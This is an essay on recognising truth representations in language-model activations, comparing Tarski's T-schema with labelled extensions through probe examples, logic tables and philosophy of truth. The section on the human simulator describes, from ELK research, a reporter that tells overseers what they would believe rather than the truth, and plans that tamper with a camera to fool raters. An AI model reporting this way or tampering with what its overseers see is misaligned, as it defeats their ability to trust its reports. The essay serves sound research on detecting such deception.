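# Recognising a truth representation inside a language model: by the T-schema or by its extension

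## Truth predicates, activations and the two criteria

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It computes many thousands of numbers for each prediction, and researchers search those numbers for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. Such a pattern is a truth representation. People want one because a model's output is a poor guide to truth. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to write text that people rate highly may make mistakes the raters cannot catch. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave both problems as their reason for looking inside the model instead of relying on its output.

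Researchers can't easily tell when they have found a language model's representation of truth. The model's activations carry information about many properties of a sentence, such as its topic, whether it contains the word "not", or whether most people would agree with it. In any set of examples, some of these properties correlate well with truth. A pattern that separates the true examples from the false ones may therefore represent truth or one of these other properties.

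A researcher can check whether a pattern of activations in a language model represents truth by testing whether it obeys the same logic as the word "true", or by comparing it with statements whose truth people have already established. Both methods go back to the older problem in logic of saying what makes a word mean "true".

### The T-schema and Convention T

Take the sentence "Paris is in France". Anyone who calls it true is committed to Paris being in France, and anyone who grants that Paris is in France has to grant that the sentence is true:

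> "Paris is in France" is true if and only if Paris is in France.

The T-schema is "'p' is true if and only if p", where a sentence replaces p. Each filled-in case is called a T-sentence. The two sides of a T-sentence are about different things, even though the schema looks trivial. In "'Paris is in France' is true if and only if Paris is in France", the left side is about a string of four words, which the quotation marks name, and the right side is about a city. Philosophers call the schema disquotational because "is true" in effect removes the quotation marks, taking the speaker from the words back to the world.

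A truth predicate is an expression that applies to a sentence just when the sentence is true. English has "is true", but there could be others, including a numerical feature inside a machine. The extension of a predicate is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "mammal" is the set of all mammals, and the extension of a truth predicate is the set of all true sentences.

We can identify a truth predicate by its rule, the T-schema, or by its extension, but using the extension takes far more knowledge. Anyone can assert, without examining the tree, that "The oldest oak in Sherwood Forest has an even number of leaves" is true if and only if the oldest oak in Sherwood Forest has an even number of leaves. To decide whether the sentence belongs to the extension of "true", someone has to count the leaves.

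The Polish logician Alfred Tarski turned the schema into a test. He wanted to define truth for a given language and needed a way to judge whether a proposed definition captured the ordinary notion. Under Convention T, which he first published in 1933, a definition is adequate if every T-sentence for the language follows from it. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, described each T-sentence as a partial definition, which explains what it means for one particular sentence to be true. The full definition must imply all the T-sentences, and a language can have infinitely many. For a language with finitely many sentences, truth can be defined simply by listing the true ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* records that Tarski did this in one of his examples.

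Tarski treated the T-sentences as a test that a definition of truth must pass, and he allowed that there might be more to say about truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists hold that the instances of the schema capture everything significant about applying the notion of truth. Their opponents accept the instances too but think they leave something out. Tarski also remarked that his adequacy condition leaves just one possible extension for "true". His remark concerns definitions whose author can use the sentences on the right-hand side and not merely name them, so it does not guarantee that the T-schema and the extension will agree as criteria for a pattern of activations in a model.

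Tarski also insisted on distinguishing the object language, which is the language being discussed, from the metalanguage, which is used to discuss it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* illustrates this with German as the object language and English as the metalanguage. A T-sentence then reads: "Paris liegt in Frankreich" is true in German if and only if Paris is in France. The word "true" belongs to English, which also needs a name for every German sentence and a way to express its meaning. Tarski kept the two languages apart because a language that contains its own truth predicate can form sentences that deny their own truth, and these lead to contradiction. He also thought that truth could be rigorously defined only for languages with an exactly specified structure, and that everyday languages allowed an approximation at best.

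The distinction between object language and metalanguage carries over fairly well to language models. The statements a researcher feeds in are the object language. The candidate truth predicate is a feature of the model's activations as it processes these statements, not a word in them. The researcher describes both in a metalanguage. Tarski's warning about natural language also applies, because the statements are ordinary English.

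### From a statement to a score

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text in layers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and the layers then revise that vector based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

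Each layer makes its revisions in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. An attention block brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately. Both blocks work by addition: they leave the old vector in place and add something to it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, put the whole update in one line:

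$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at some token after layer $\ell$, called the activation at that layer and token. The two $\Delta$ terms are what the two blocks add. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They gave it statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and took the activation at the full stop. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token is the only position that can have gathered information from the entire statement. This gives 32 vectors per statement, one for each layer, each with 4,096 entries.

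A linear probe boils one of those vectors down to a single number. The technique is older than its use on truth. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. The linear version computes

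$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $b$ is a single number that shifts the total. The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes that total into the range between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 0.5, and the researcher reads anything above that as "true".

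Geometrically, an activation $h$ is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, $w$ is an arrow in that space, and $w \cdot h$ measures how far along the arrow the point lies. A $w$ along which true and false statements separate is therefore called a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues drop the shift $b$ because they first subtract the average activation from every vector, while Burns and colleagues keep it. Neither choice changes the model's weights.

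The difficulty is in picking $w$. With suitable weights, the same formula can detect French text or angry text equally well, so the formula alone doesn't determine which $w$ represents truth.

### Two criteria and four statements

Under the disquotational criterion, a representation counts as a truth predicate if it behaves as the T-schema and its consequences require. Applying the criterion does not require a list of truths. The most useful consequence is that a negated sentence is true exactly when the plain one is not. This follows because "Paris is not in France" is true if and only if Paris is not in France, and "Paris is in France" is true if and only if Paris is in France. For a probe with scores between 0 and 1, the scores of a statement and its negation should therefore add up to 1, with one clearly high and the other clearly low. Burns and colleagues' method assumes that truth has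 consistency properties of this sort and that few other features in a model share them.

Under the extensional criterion, a representation counts as a truth predicate if it applies to the sentences people independently know to be true and not to those they know to be false. Testing this requires a set of statements labelled true or false, and the probe passes if its scores agree with the labels.

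The two criteria give different results in a toy case. Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. The first is 2 for an affirmative statement and −2 for a negated one, and the second is 2 for a true statement and −2 for a false one. A researcher who cannot tell what the entries represent ends up with the probe $w = (1, 0)$, $b = 0$.

| Statement | Activation | w·h + b | Score | In fact |
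|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.88 | true |
| Paris is not in France. | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0.12 | false |
| Riga is in Estonia. | (2, −2) | 2 | 0.88 | false |
| Riga is not in Estonia. | (−2, 2) | −2 | 0.12 | true |

The probe satisfies the disquotational criterion perfectly, as far as these four statements can test it. The scores for each statement and its negation sum to 1, with one high and one low. The scores also fit a coherent map of Europe in which Riga is in Estonia. But Riga is the capital of Latvia. The probe detects only the absence of the word "not", so by the extensional criterion it gets two statements right and two wrong, as would be expected from guessing.

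This is not peculiar to the example. Four statements can be sorted into true and false in sixteen ways. Four of those ways respect both negations, and only one of the four matches the real map.

With $w = (0, 1)$, the probe passes both tests. With $w = (0, -1)$, it gets every statement wrong but still passes the disquotational test, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the negation pattern intact. Burns and colleagues met this problem because their training procedure does not settle which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations they used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels. They also describe a way to settle it without labels in principle, using statements joined by "and".

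The opposite failure occurs in real models. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on labelled affirmative statements about cities and tested them on further statements of the same kind. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect, so they passed the extensional test on those statements. The researchers then tested them on the negated versions, measuring the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. In layers 4 to 10 this probability was near 0, so false statements like "Paris is not in France" almost always scored above true ones like "Paris is not in Australia". The fault disappeared in the middle layers. One could have detected it without labels, because a high score for a plain statement went together with a relatively high score for its negation, when it should have gone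 with a low one.

Labels on the negated statements would also have exposed the fault, but the same problem would remain for other kinds of statement, since there is always some kind that the labels do not cover. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) notes that such probes may be picking up "other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

### Why the choice matters

People can label statements as true or false only when they already know the answer, but they want a truth representation for cases where they don't, such as a long proof that no reviewer can follow or a program with a flaw that every reviewer missed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the primary challenge as finding patterns that still hold on questions whose answers human evaluators cannot verify.

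A researcher who relies on the extensional criterion has to extrapolate from easy cases to hard ones, and the easy cases cannot distinguish truth from what people would take to be true. This is a concern in work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes it as natural, though undesirable, for a system to generalise towards answers that humans would evaluate as true. The disquotational criterion still applies to statements people cannot check, since anyone can write down their negations. Its weakness, shown in the table, is that a probe can satisfy it and still label as true a statement that puts Riga in the wrong country.

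Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compared methods that use no labels with methods that learn from easy labelled cases, using datasets that were hard in ways they expect real tasks to be. Some datasets contained a feature more prominent to the model than truth, some had training examples that were nearly all correct, and some included questions with no definite answer. No method of either kind did reliably well on any of the three types of dataset. The researchers had to score every method, including the label-free ones, against known correct answers, and they point out that no such answers would be available for tasks beyond human ability.

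## What the T-schema settles and what it leaves open

### Two predicates, one extension

Tarski's remark that his condition leaves just one possible extension for "true" has a short proof. Take a language with no truth predicate of its own, as Tarski required in order to avoid paradox. Suppose the metalanguage contains two predicates, True₁ and True₂, and someone accepts every T-sentence for each of them. Let s be any sentence of the object language and p its counterpart in the metalanguage. Then

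$$\text{True}_1(s) \leftrightarrow p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{True}_2(s) \leftrightarrow p$$

If True₁ applies to s, then p. If p, then True₂ applies to s. The same steps work in reverse, so True₁ applies to s exactly when True₂ does. This holds for every sentence s, so the two predicates have the same extension.

Anyone can follow this proof without knowing whether p. If s is the sentence about the oldest oak in Sherwood Forest, the proof shows that either both predicates apply to s or neither does, and we don't have to count the oak's leaves to establish this. For the same reason, we can't use the proof to find out what the extension is.

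*Qiana* (2026), which presents a logic for reasoning about what holds in different contexts, includes a proof that such a truth predicate can be added to any consistent theory that lacks one without creating a contradiction. The proof takes a situation, real or imaginary, in which the theory holds, and applies the predicate to exactly the sentences that hold there, which makes every T-sentence true. But if Riga is in Latvia in one situation and in Estonia in another, this method gives the predicate two different extensions, each of which satisfies every T-sentence in its own situation. The uniqueness proof compares predicates within a single situation, so it doesn't help identify which situation is the actual one.

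Logicians call a theory of truth typed if it restricts the schema to sentences that don't contain the truth predicate. Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, note that adding typed disquotational truth to a theory of arithmetic doesn't make any new arithmetical statements provable. The recipe in *Qiana* shows why the same is true of geography. Every situation that fits the original theory still fits it after truth is added.

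### Who supplies the right-hand side

For the English word "true", people accept the T-sentences outright. McGee, in *Two Conceptions of Truth?*, describes a disquotational conception on which they are true by definition. A researcher can't stipulate this for a pattern of activations. Call the pattern F, and let it apply to a statement whenever the probe's score is above 0.5. Now consider the claim

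> F applies to "Riga is in Estonia" if and only if Riga is in Estonia.

This is an ordinary empirical claim that could easily be false. To check it, the researcher has to read the score, understand the sentence, and be in a position to assert or deny that Riga is in Estonia.

The claim that F conforms to the T-schema could refer to any of three tests, which differ in where the right-hand side comes from.

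In the *fact test*, the tester supplies it from her own knowledge. She goes through a sample of statements and checks that F applies to "p" exactly when she is prepared to assert p. But the statements she is prepared to assert are the ones she would label true. For a sample S, her check comes to

$$\{s \in S : F(s)\} = \{s \in S : s \text{ is true}\}$$

and this is the extensional criterion. The wording mentions the schema, but the work is done by the labels, and the test stops where her knowledge stops.

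In the *acceptance test*, the model's answers supply the right-hand side of the schema. The tester asks the model whether p and checks that F applies to "p" exactly when the model accepts that p. The uniqueness argument works here too, with "the model accepts that p" in place of "p", so all features that pass have the same extension, the set of statements the model accepts. This set differs from the set of truths wherever the model is wrong. The tester also has to decide what counts as acceptance, because a model's answer to a question may differ from what it holds true.

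In the *consequence test*, the tester works out from the schema how the truth of one sentence must relate to the truth of others, then checks that F satisfies those relations, without anyone supplying p.

To see the tests come apart, imagine a model that has picked up from bad text that Riga is in Estonia and otherwise knows its geography. Here is how three possible versions of F would fare:

| What F follows | Fact test | Acceptance test | Consequence test |
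|---|---|---|---|
| The actual map | passes | fails | passes |
| The model's answers | fails | passes | passes, if the answers are consistent |
| A consistent fiction in which Paris is in Spain | fails | fails | passes |

Only the fact test is equivalent to the extensional criterion. The consequence test is the version of the disquotational criterion that researchers can apply without labels, and it is the easiest test to pass.

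### From the schema to the negation rule

The rule that a negated sentence is true exactly when the plain one is not takes four lines to derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the ingredients in its article on deflationism:

1. "p" is true if and only if p. (the schema)
2. "p" is not true if and only if not p. (from line 1, negating both sides)
3. "Not p" is true if and only if not p. (the schema again, for the sentence "not p")
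4. "Not p" is true if and only if "p" is not true. (from lines 2 and 3)

Warranted assertibility does not follow the rule in line 4, because someone may lack the evidence to assert either a sentence or its negation.

In the first three lines, p appears outside quotation marks, so checking any of them for a candidate feature would require knowing whether p. In line 4, p appears only inside quotation marks. That line concerns only which sentences are true given which others are, so a tester can check the rule without knowing any geography.

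"And" works similarly. By the schema, "p and q" is true if and only if p and q. Applying the schema to "p" and to "q" then gives the rule that "p and q" is true exactly when "p" is true and "q" is true. The rule for "or" follows in the same way.

### Counting the valuations

An atomic sentence is one that contains no "not", "and" or "or". Suppose there are n of them and they are independent, meaning that any combination of truth and falsity among them is possible. A valuation can assign either true or false to each one, which gives 2ⁿ possible assignments. The rules then fix the value of every compound sentence, so exactly 2ⁿ valuations obey all the rules, and one of them is correct.

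The four statements about Paris and Riga were the case n = 2. For n = 3, let a be "Paris is in France", b "Riga is in Estonia" and c "Oslo is in Norway". The table lists all eight valuations with three of the compound sentences.

| Row | a | b | c | not b | a and b | b or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | false | true | true |
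| 3 (correct) | true | false | true | true | false | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | true | false | false |
| 5 | false | true | true | false | false | true |
| 6 | false | true | false | false | false | true |
| 7 | false | false | true | true | false | true |
| 8 | false | false | false | true | false | false |

There are 64 ways to sort these six sentences into true and false, and the rules allow only eight of them. Adding more compound sentences built from a, b and c can't reduce that number, because each row already determines their values.

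Each label on an atomic sentence halves the number of rows left in the table. Knowing that Paris is in France leaves rows 1 to 4. Also knowing that Riga is not in Estonia leaves rows 3 and 4, which differ only on the sentence about Oslo. Labelling k of n atomic sentences leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ valuations, so if 980 of 1,000 independent statements are labelled, 2²⁰ valuations remain, a little over a million.

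Labels on compound sentences differ in how much they rule out. Learning that "a and b" is true settles both a and b and leaves two of the eight rows. Learning that it is false removes only those two and leaves six.

Real statements are rarely independent. Suppose the statements are "Riga is in Estonia", "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is in Lithuania", and Riga has to be in exactly one of the three countries. Then only three of the eight valuations remain possible. But the tester ruled out the other five by adding a fact about geography that doesn't follow from the T-schema, and two of the remaining three still place Riga in the wrong country.

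Logic permits 2ⁿ valuations, but it doesn't follow that a model's activations contain a feature for each of them, or for more than a few. Burns and colleagues assume that few other features share truth's consistency. That assumption may therefore still hold, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Swapping true and false

Reversing any truth predicate preserves the negation pattern, as it did for the probe in the Paris and Riga example. Let F be a feature that applies to all the truths and nothing else, and let G apply to a sentence exactly when F doesn't. Then G applies to "not p" exactly when F does not apply to "not p". Because F obeys the negation rule, this happens exactly when F applies to "p", which is when G does not apply to "p". So G obeys the negation rule as well as F does, and contrast-consistent search, the training procedure of Burns and colleagues, can't distinguish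 them.

"And" breaks the tie. The conjunction rule requires G to apply to "p and q" exactly when it applies to both parts.

| p | q | G applies to p | G applies to q | Rule requires for "p and q" | G applies to "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | no | no | no |
| true | false | no | yes | no | yes |
| false | true | yes | no | no | yes |
| false | false | yes | yes | yes | yes |

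G follows the rule when the two conjuncts have the same truth value and breaks it when they differ. Burns and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Suppose a probe sorts statements into two groups, with "Paris is in France" in one and "Riga is in Estonia" in the other. Whichever group is the true one, exactly one of these statements is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group containing that statement is the false group. Joining them with "or" should give a statement in the true group. The procedure depends on the model being able to work out the truth value of a conjunction.

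The procedure decides which end of a given direction means "true", but it can't rule out a valuation that is wrong about every atomic sentence. For example, row 6 of the earlier table assigns false to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", and true to "Riga is in Estonia". All three values are wrong, but the row still obeys the conjunction rule because it derives the values of compound sentences from these wrong values instead of reversing the compound sentences' correct values.

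The procedure also relies on the tester knowing which word means "and". G treats "and" exactly as a truth predicate treats "or", and vice versa. To someone who confused the two words, G would seem to pass the test and F would seem to fail it. Nobody has this trouble with English, but the possibility shows that even the consequence test assumes some knowledge of what the language means.

### Understanding and interpreting sentences

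The philosopher Hartry Field ties truth to what the speaker understands. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, calling "Snow is white" true adds no content, for the speaker, to what the sentence already conveys when she uses it. The two sides of the T-sentence are cognitively equivalent for her, so the T-sentence is a conceptual necessity. What Field calls purely disquotational truth therefore covers only sentences the speaker understands. Someone who knows no Finnish can't fill in the right-hand side for a Finnish sentence until she finds a translation.

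This restriction also answers the objection that snow being white doesn't seem to be enough to make the sentence "Snow is white" true, because the sentence also has to mean that snow is white. Field replies that the schema applies to interpreted sentences, which already have their meaning.

The drawback is that truth in this sense does not depend on how people use words. In *Against Disquotation*, Heck quotes Field's remark that to call "Snow is white" disquotationally true "is simply to call snow white", and argues that the equivalence must also hold in claims about what might have been. If English speakers had used "white" for the colour of grass, "Snow is white" would still have been disquotationally true, since snow would still have been white. Field accepts such results.

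This is a problem for a researcher with a probe, because the right-hand sides of her T-sentences for F rely on her own understanding of "Riga", but she wants to know about a system that learned the word from text and may connect it with other things. If F applies to "Riga is in Estonia", F may not represent truth, the model may be wrong about Riga, or the name may work differently in the model. McGee contrasts disquotational truth with a correspondence conception, on which a sentence gets its truth conditions from the linguistic practices of speakers. That conception at least leaves room to ask what a sentence's truth conditions are for the model.

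Another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, used T-sentences to answer this sort of question about people. Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth. Davidson took truth for granted and used T-sentences to work out what a stranger's words mean. Suppose an interpreter who knows no German notices that Kurt assents to "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and at no other time. She proposes:

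> "Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at that time.

If she can build a systematic theory of how Kurt's words combine that yields T-sentences like this for everything he says, she can interpret him. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this project as solving for a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis's version starts instead from all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers proposes a computational version for AI systems, which would start from the system's algorithm, its internal states and the relevant facts about its environment. A researcher who probes activations is working on a small part of this computational version.

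Michael Dummett objected to Davidson's use of T-sentences, arguing that they can't explain both what sentences mean and what truth is. Paul Horwich compared the attempt to having "a single equation and two unknowns". The interpreter faces a similar problem with her evidence. She observes that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true, which doesn't make it true. If he assents to it in bright sunshine, he may have a false belief about the weather, or the sentence may mean something other than "It is raining".

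Davidson needed further constraints to separate meaning from belief. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) takes the three constraints in its title from his work. Coherence requires Kurt's beliefs to fit together. Charity requires the interpreter to assume that he is mostly right, judging by her own beliefs. Triangulation ties his words to objects they both respond to. For a probe, coherence corresponds to the consequence test. Charity is much closer to the fact test, because it relies on the interpreter's own opinion about whether it is raining. A researcher who chooses between F and its reverse by assuming that the model gets easy questions right is using both charity and labels.

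### What the correspondence consists in

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski makes a more basic objection to the T-schema in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), which discusses eliciting latent knowledge from a model whose internal concepts may differ from ours. He wants a definition of truth that explains why something counts as true and helps with unclear cases. Some people offer the T-schema as a precise statement of the common idea that a belief is true when it corresponds to reality, as a map does to a territory. Demski replies that the schema "only says that the predicate 'true' names the correspondence". He finds the formal theories of truth that logicians build around the schema unhelpful for the same reason. They concentrate on avoiding contradiction, which helps explain truth in logic and mathematics but hardly helps explain truth about the physical world.

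Demski also doubts that anyone can inspect the correspondence directly. He imagines Alice, who is trying to judge which of Bob's beliefs are true. Unlike the interpreter philosophers sometimes imagine, who knows all the physical facts, Alice has limited knowledge. She can only compare Bob's beliefs with her own, so where hers are mistaken, her verdicts on his may be too. Labels in a probing dataset have the same limitation, because they record what the people who wrote them believed, which is good enough for facts like the location of Paris.

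Demski tries to say what the correspondence might be. For a long time he favoured a match in causal structure. On this view, a computer model of a hurricane corresponds to the hurricane if changing the air pressure at one place in the model has the same effects as changing it in the storm. But much reasoning goes from effect to cause, as when someone infers the past from the present, so the match fails. He then considers whether a belief is about whatever it tracks. A person who sees the first domino in a row topple knows that the last one will fall. If someone secretly held the last domino upright, she would still expect it to fall, so her belief doesn't follow the facts under every intervention. Demski therefore prefers to measure tracking by correlation. If a system's reports that X correlate strongly enough with X, we can trust them, though he warns that a correlation found in training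 may not hold once the system is in use.

This answers his question, and it relies on the extensional criterion, because someone has to know whether X in enough cases to measure how well reports that X correlate with X.

Deflationists reply that Demski is asking for something that doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their position with two true statements, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. Venezuela's political history explains the first, and the physics of the solar system explains the second. In their view, this leaves nothing for a general relation of correspondence to explain. Horwich grants that each true statement is true because of how something in the world is, but denies that this calls for a theory of truth beyond the T-schema's instances. *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism*, a 1994 doctoral dissertation,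 also defends deflationism and dismisses the search for a concept of truth reducible to physics as "explanatorily idle".

The usual objection to deflationism is that truth seems to explain success. Mary wants to go to a party, believes it is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and gets there because her belief is true. The deflationist can say instead that she gets there because she believes the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue and it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. This explanation is as good as the first and doesn't use the word "true". Whether this works for success in general is more controversial, and Field himself called the explanatory role of truth conditions the most serious worry about deflationism.

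The deflationist reply is a strong account of the word "true", but it leaves open whether a given pattern in a model's activations applies to the true statements.

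## Rival predicates that also satisfy the schema

The consequence test can't distinguish truth from any other predicate that matches a valuation. Most of these rivals are useless, like "true on the map where Paris is in Spain". The worrying ones are those that might be useful to a language model, such as "the evidence supports it", "most people believe it" or "an informed person would say so". The test does exclude some of these.

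### Predicates with gaps

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the philosopher Crispin Wright compared truth with warranted assertibility. A sentence is warrantedly assertible for someone whose information justifies asserting it. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a reason to think a sentence true is also a reason to assert it, but they can still apply to different sentences. Wright restates the argument for this in *Response to Commentators* (1996). It depends on what he calls neutral states of information, which justify neither a sentence nor its negation.

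Nobody has counted the leaves on the oldest oak in Sherwood Forest, so nobody has warrant to assert that the number is even, or that it isn't. Now put warranted assertibility into the negation rule:

> "Not p" is warrantedly assertible if and only if "p" is not warrantedly assertible.

For the oak, the right side holds but the left side doesn't. The T-schema entails the rule for truth, so a truth predicate can't have such a gap.

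Ian Rumfitt suggested treating denial separately, so that "is not true" would apply to a sentence when there is warrant to deny it. Wright answers that the gap remains. If "p" is not true exactly when there is warrant to deny it, then the negation rule requires warrant to deny "not p" exactly when there is none to deny "p". But if nobody has counted the leaves, there is no warrant to deny either sentence. A researcher who found one feature for "supported" and another for "refuted" would have the same problem.

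Wright meant this as an objection to deflationism. He argued that if the schema makes truth a different standard from warrant, meeting that standard must consist in something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Field and Horwich's reply that "true" here only generalises over rules like "assert that snow is white only if snow is white". The derivation is sound whichever side is right.

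Suppose a feature tracks evidential support and scores 0.1 for the oak sentence and 0.1 for its negation. The scores add up to 0.2 instead of 1, so a researcher can see the fault without labels, but only if she includes questions like the one about the oak. The same feature would pass on a sample of capital cities, where the evidence settles every question.

### Sources with an opinion on everything

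Kölbel (1997), in *Wright's Argument from Neutrality*, points out that warrant is always relative to some state of information, and that Wright shows only that warrant differs from truth in some of those states. A complete state of information would justify either the sentence or its negation for every sentence, so warrant relative to that state would obey the negation rule. Kölbel adds that our actual information is never complete. But a probing experiment uses a finite sample, so the information only has to be complete for the statements in that sample.

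It doesn't have to be accurate either. Suppose a person accepts or rejects every sentence, never accepts both a sentence and its negation, and accepts everything that follows logically from what she accepts. Let F apply to the sentences she accepts.

- **"Not".** She accepts at least one of "p" and "not p" because she has a view on everything, and at most one because she is consistent. So F applies to "not p" exactly when it doesn't apply to "p".
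- **"And".** If she accepts "p and q", she accepts both parts, since they follow from it. If she accepts both parts, she accepts "p and q" for the same reason.
- **"Or".** If she accepts either part, she accepts "p or q". If she accepts neither, she accepts both negations, and these rule out "p or q".

So F is a valuation even if she makes mistakes about geography. A novelist who had settled every detail of an imaginary world would also supply one.

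"Most people in the group accept it" obeys the negation rule but can break the rule for "and", even when each person is consistent. Suppose Anna accepts p and q, Ben accepts p but not q, and Cara accepts q but not p. A majority accepts p and a majority accepts q, but only Anna accepts "p and q". "More likely than not" has the same problem. If p and q are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, "p and q" has a probability of 0.36.

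| Predicate | Negation rule | Rule for "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has said it | can fail, as people have said both | can fail |
| The evidence supports it | fails where there is no evidence either way | can fail, if support means high probability |
| It is more likely than not | passes, except for ties | can fail |
| Most of an odd-numbered group accept it | passes, if each member is consistent and has a view | can fail |
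| One consistent person with a view on everything accepts it | passes | passes |

Testing "and" as well as "not" catches rivals that the negation rule misses. But no further rule of logic will catch the predicate in the last row.

### The human simulator

Training could produce a predicate like the one in the last row. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor receives a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they rate best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the top-rated video may come from a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

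The predictor's internal states should contain information about the tampering, because predicting the video correctly requires it. The researchers therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that reads those states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

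Two different reporters would give the same answers in every simple case, so the training procedure would score them equally. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's states into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude. If the people labelling the cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces the mistake.

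Labels on simple cases therefore can't separate these reporters, and the consequence test helps only if the simulated person has gaps or contradictions in her views. A realistic person would be unsure about many things, so the test might expose a human simulator that reproduces her uncertainty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a version that avoids this by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose one possible world that fits what the person has seen. It then answers as if that world were the actual one. For any one video, its answers are definite and consistent, so they form a valuation.

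Christiano and colleagues also consider checking a reporter's consistency across different inputs. Two plans might have nearly the same actions and videos, with tampering that a person could see in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which might look suspicious. This check is stronger than the negation rule because it compares answers about different situations. It isn't purely formal, though, since someone has to judge that tampering is unlikely to happen under only one of two such similar plans. Christiano and colleagues also think a bad reporter could learn to look consistent across inputs.

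### Newman's objection and Putnam's argument

Philosophers had already run into this problem with scientific theories. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts but not what those relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this amounts to almost no knowledge. *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, by Demopoulos and Friedman, sets out his argument.

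Suppose that, according to a theory, there are four objects, and some relation links one of them to each of the other three but no other pair. Take any four objects and call them a, α, β and γ. The pairs a–α, a–β and a–γ have the required pattern, so a relation with that structure exists. Newman answered the objection that a list of pairs isn't a real relation by linking two objects whenever their names come from different alphabets, which is a real relation and gives the same pattern. The theory's only content is therefore that there are four objects. Russell conceded in a letter that his statements about structure were "either false or trivial".

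Russell's theory also contained terms for things we perceive, which keep their ordinary meaning, so its observable consequences are informative. Beyond those consequences, the theory still only constrains the number of objects. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) notes that the exact result depends on how one separates observable from theoretical terms, but that the different versions have much the same outcome.

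Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that *some* relations fit the theory, which amounts to a claim about the number of objects. On the second, we know the particular structure of the world's relations, which is a good deal more, though we still don't know which objects occupy which places. A researcher who searches a model for some feature that obeys the rules of truth has only the first kind of knowledge.

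Hilary Putnam later gave a similar argument about words. Take these three sentences:

- Riga is in Estonia.
- Riga is not in Latvia.
- Oslo is in Norway.

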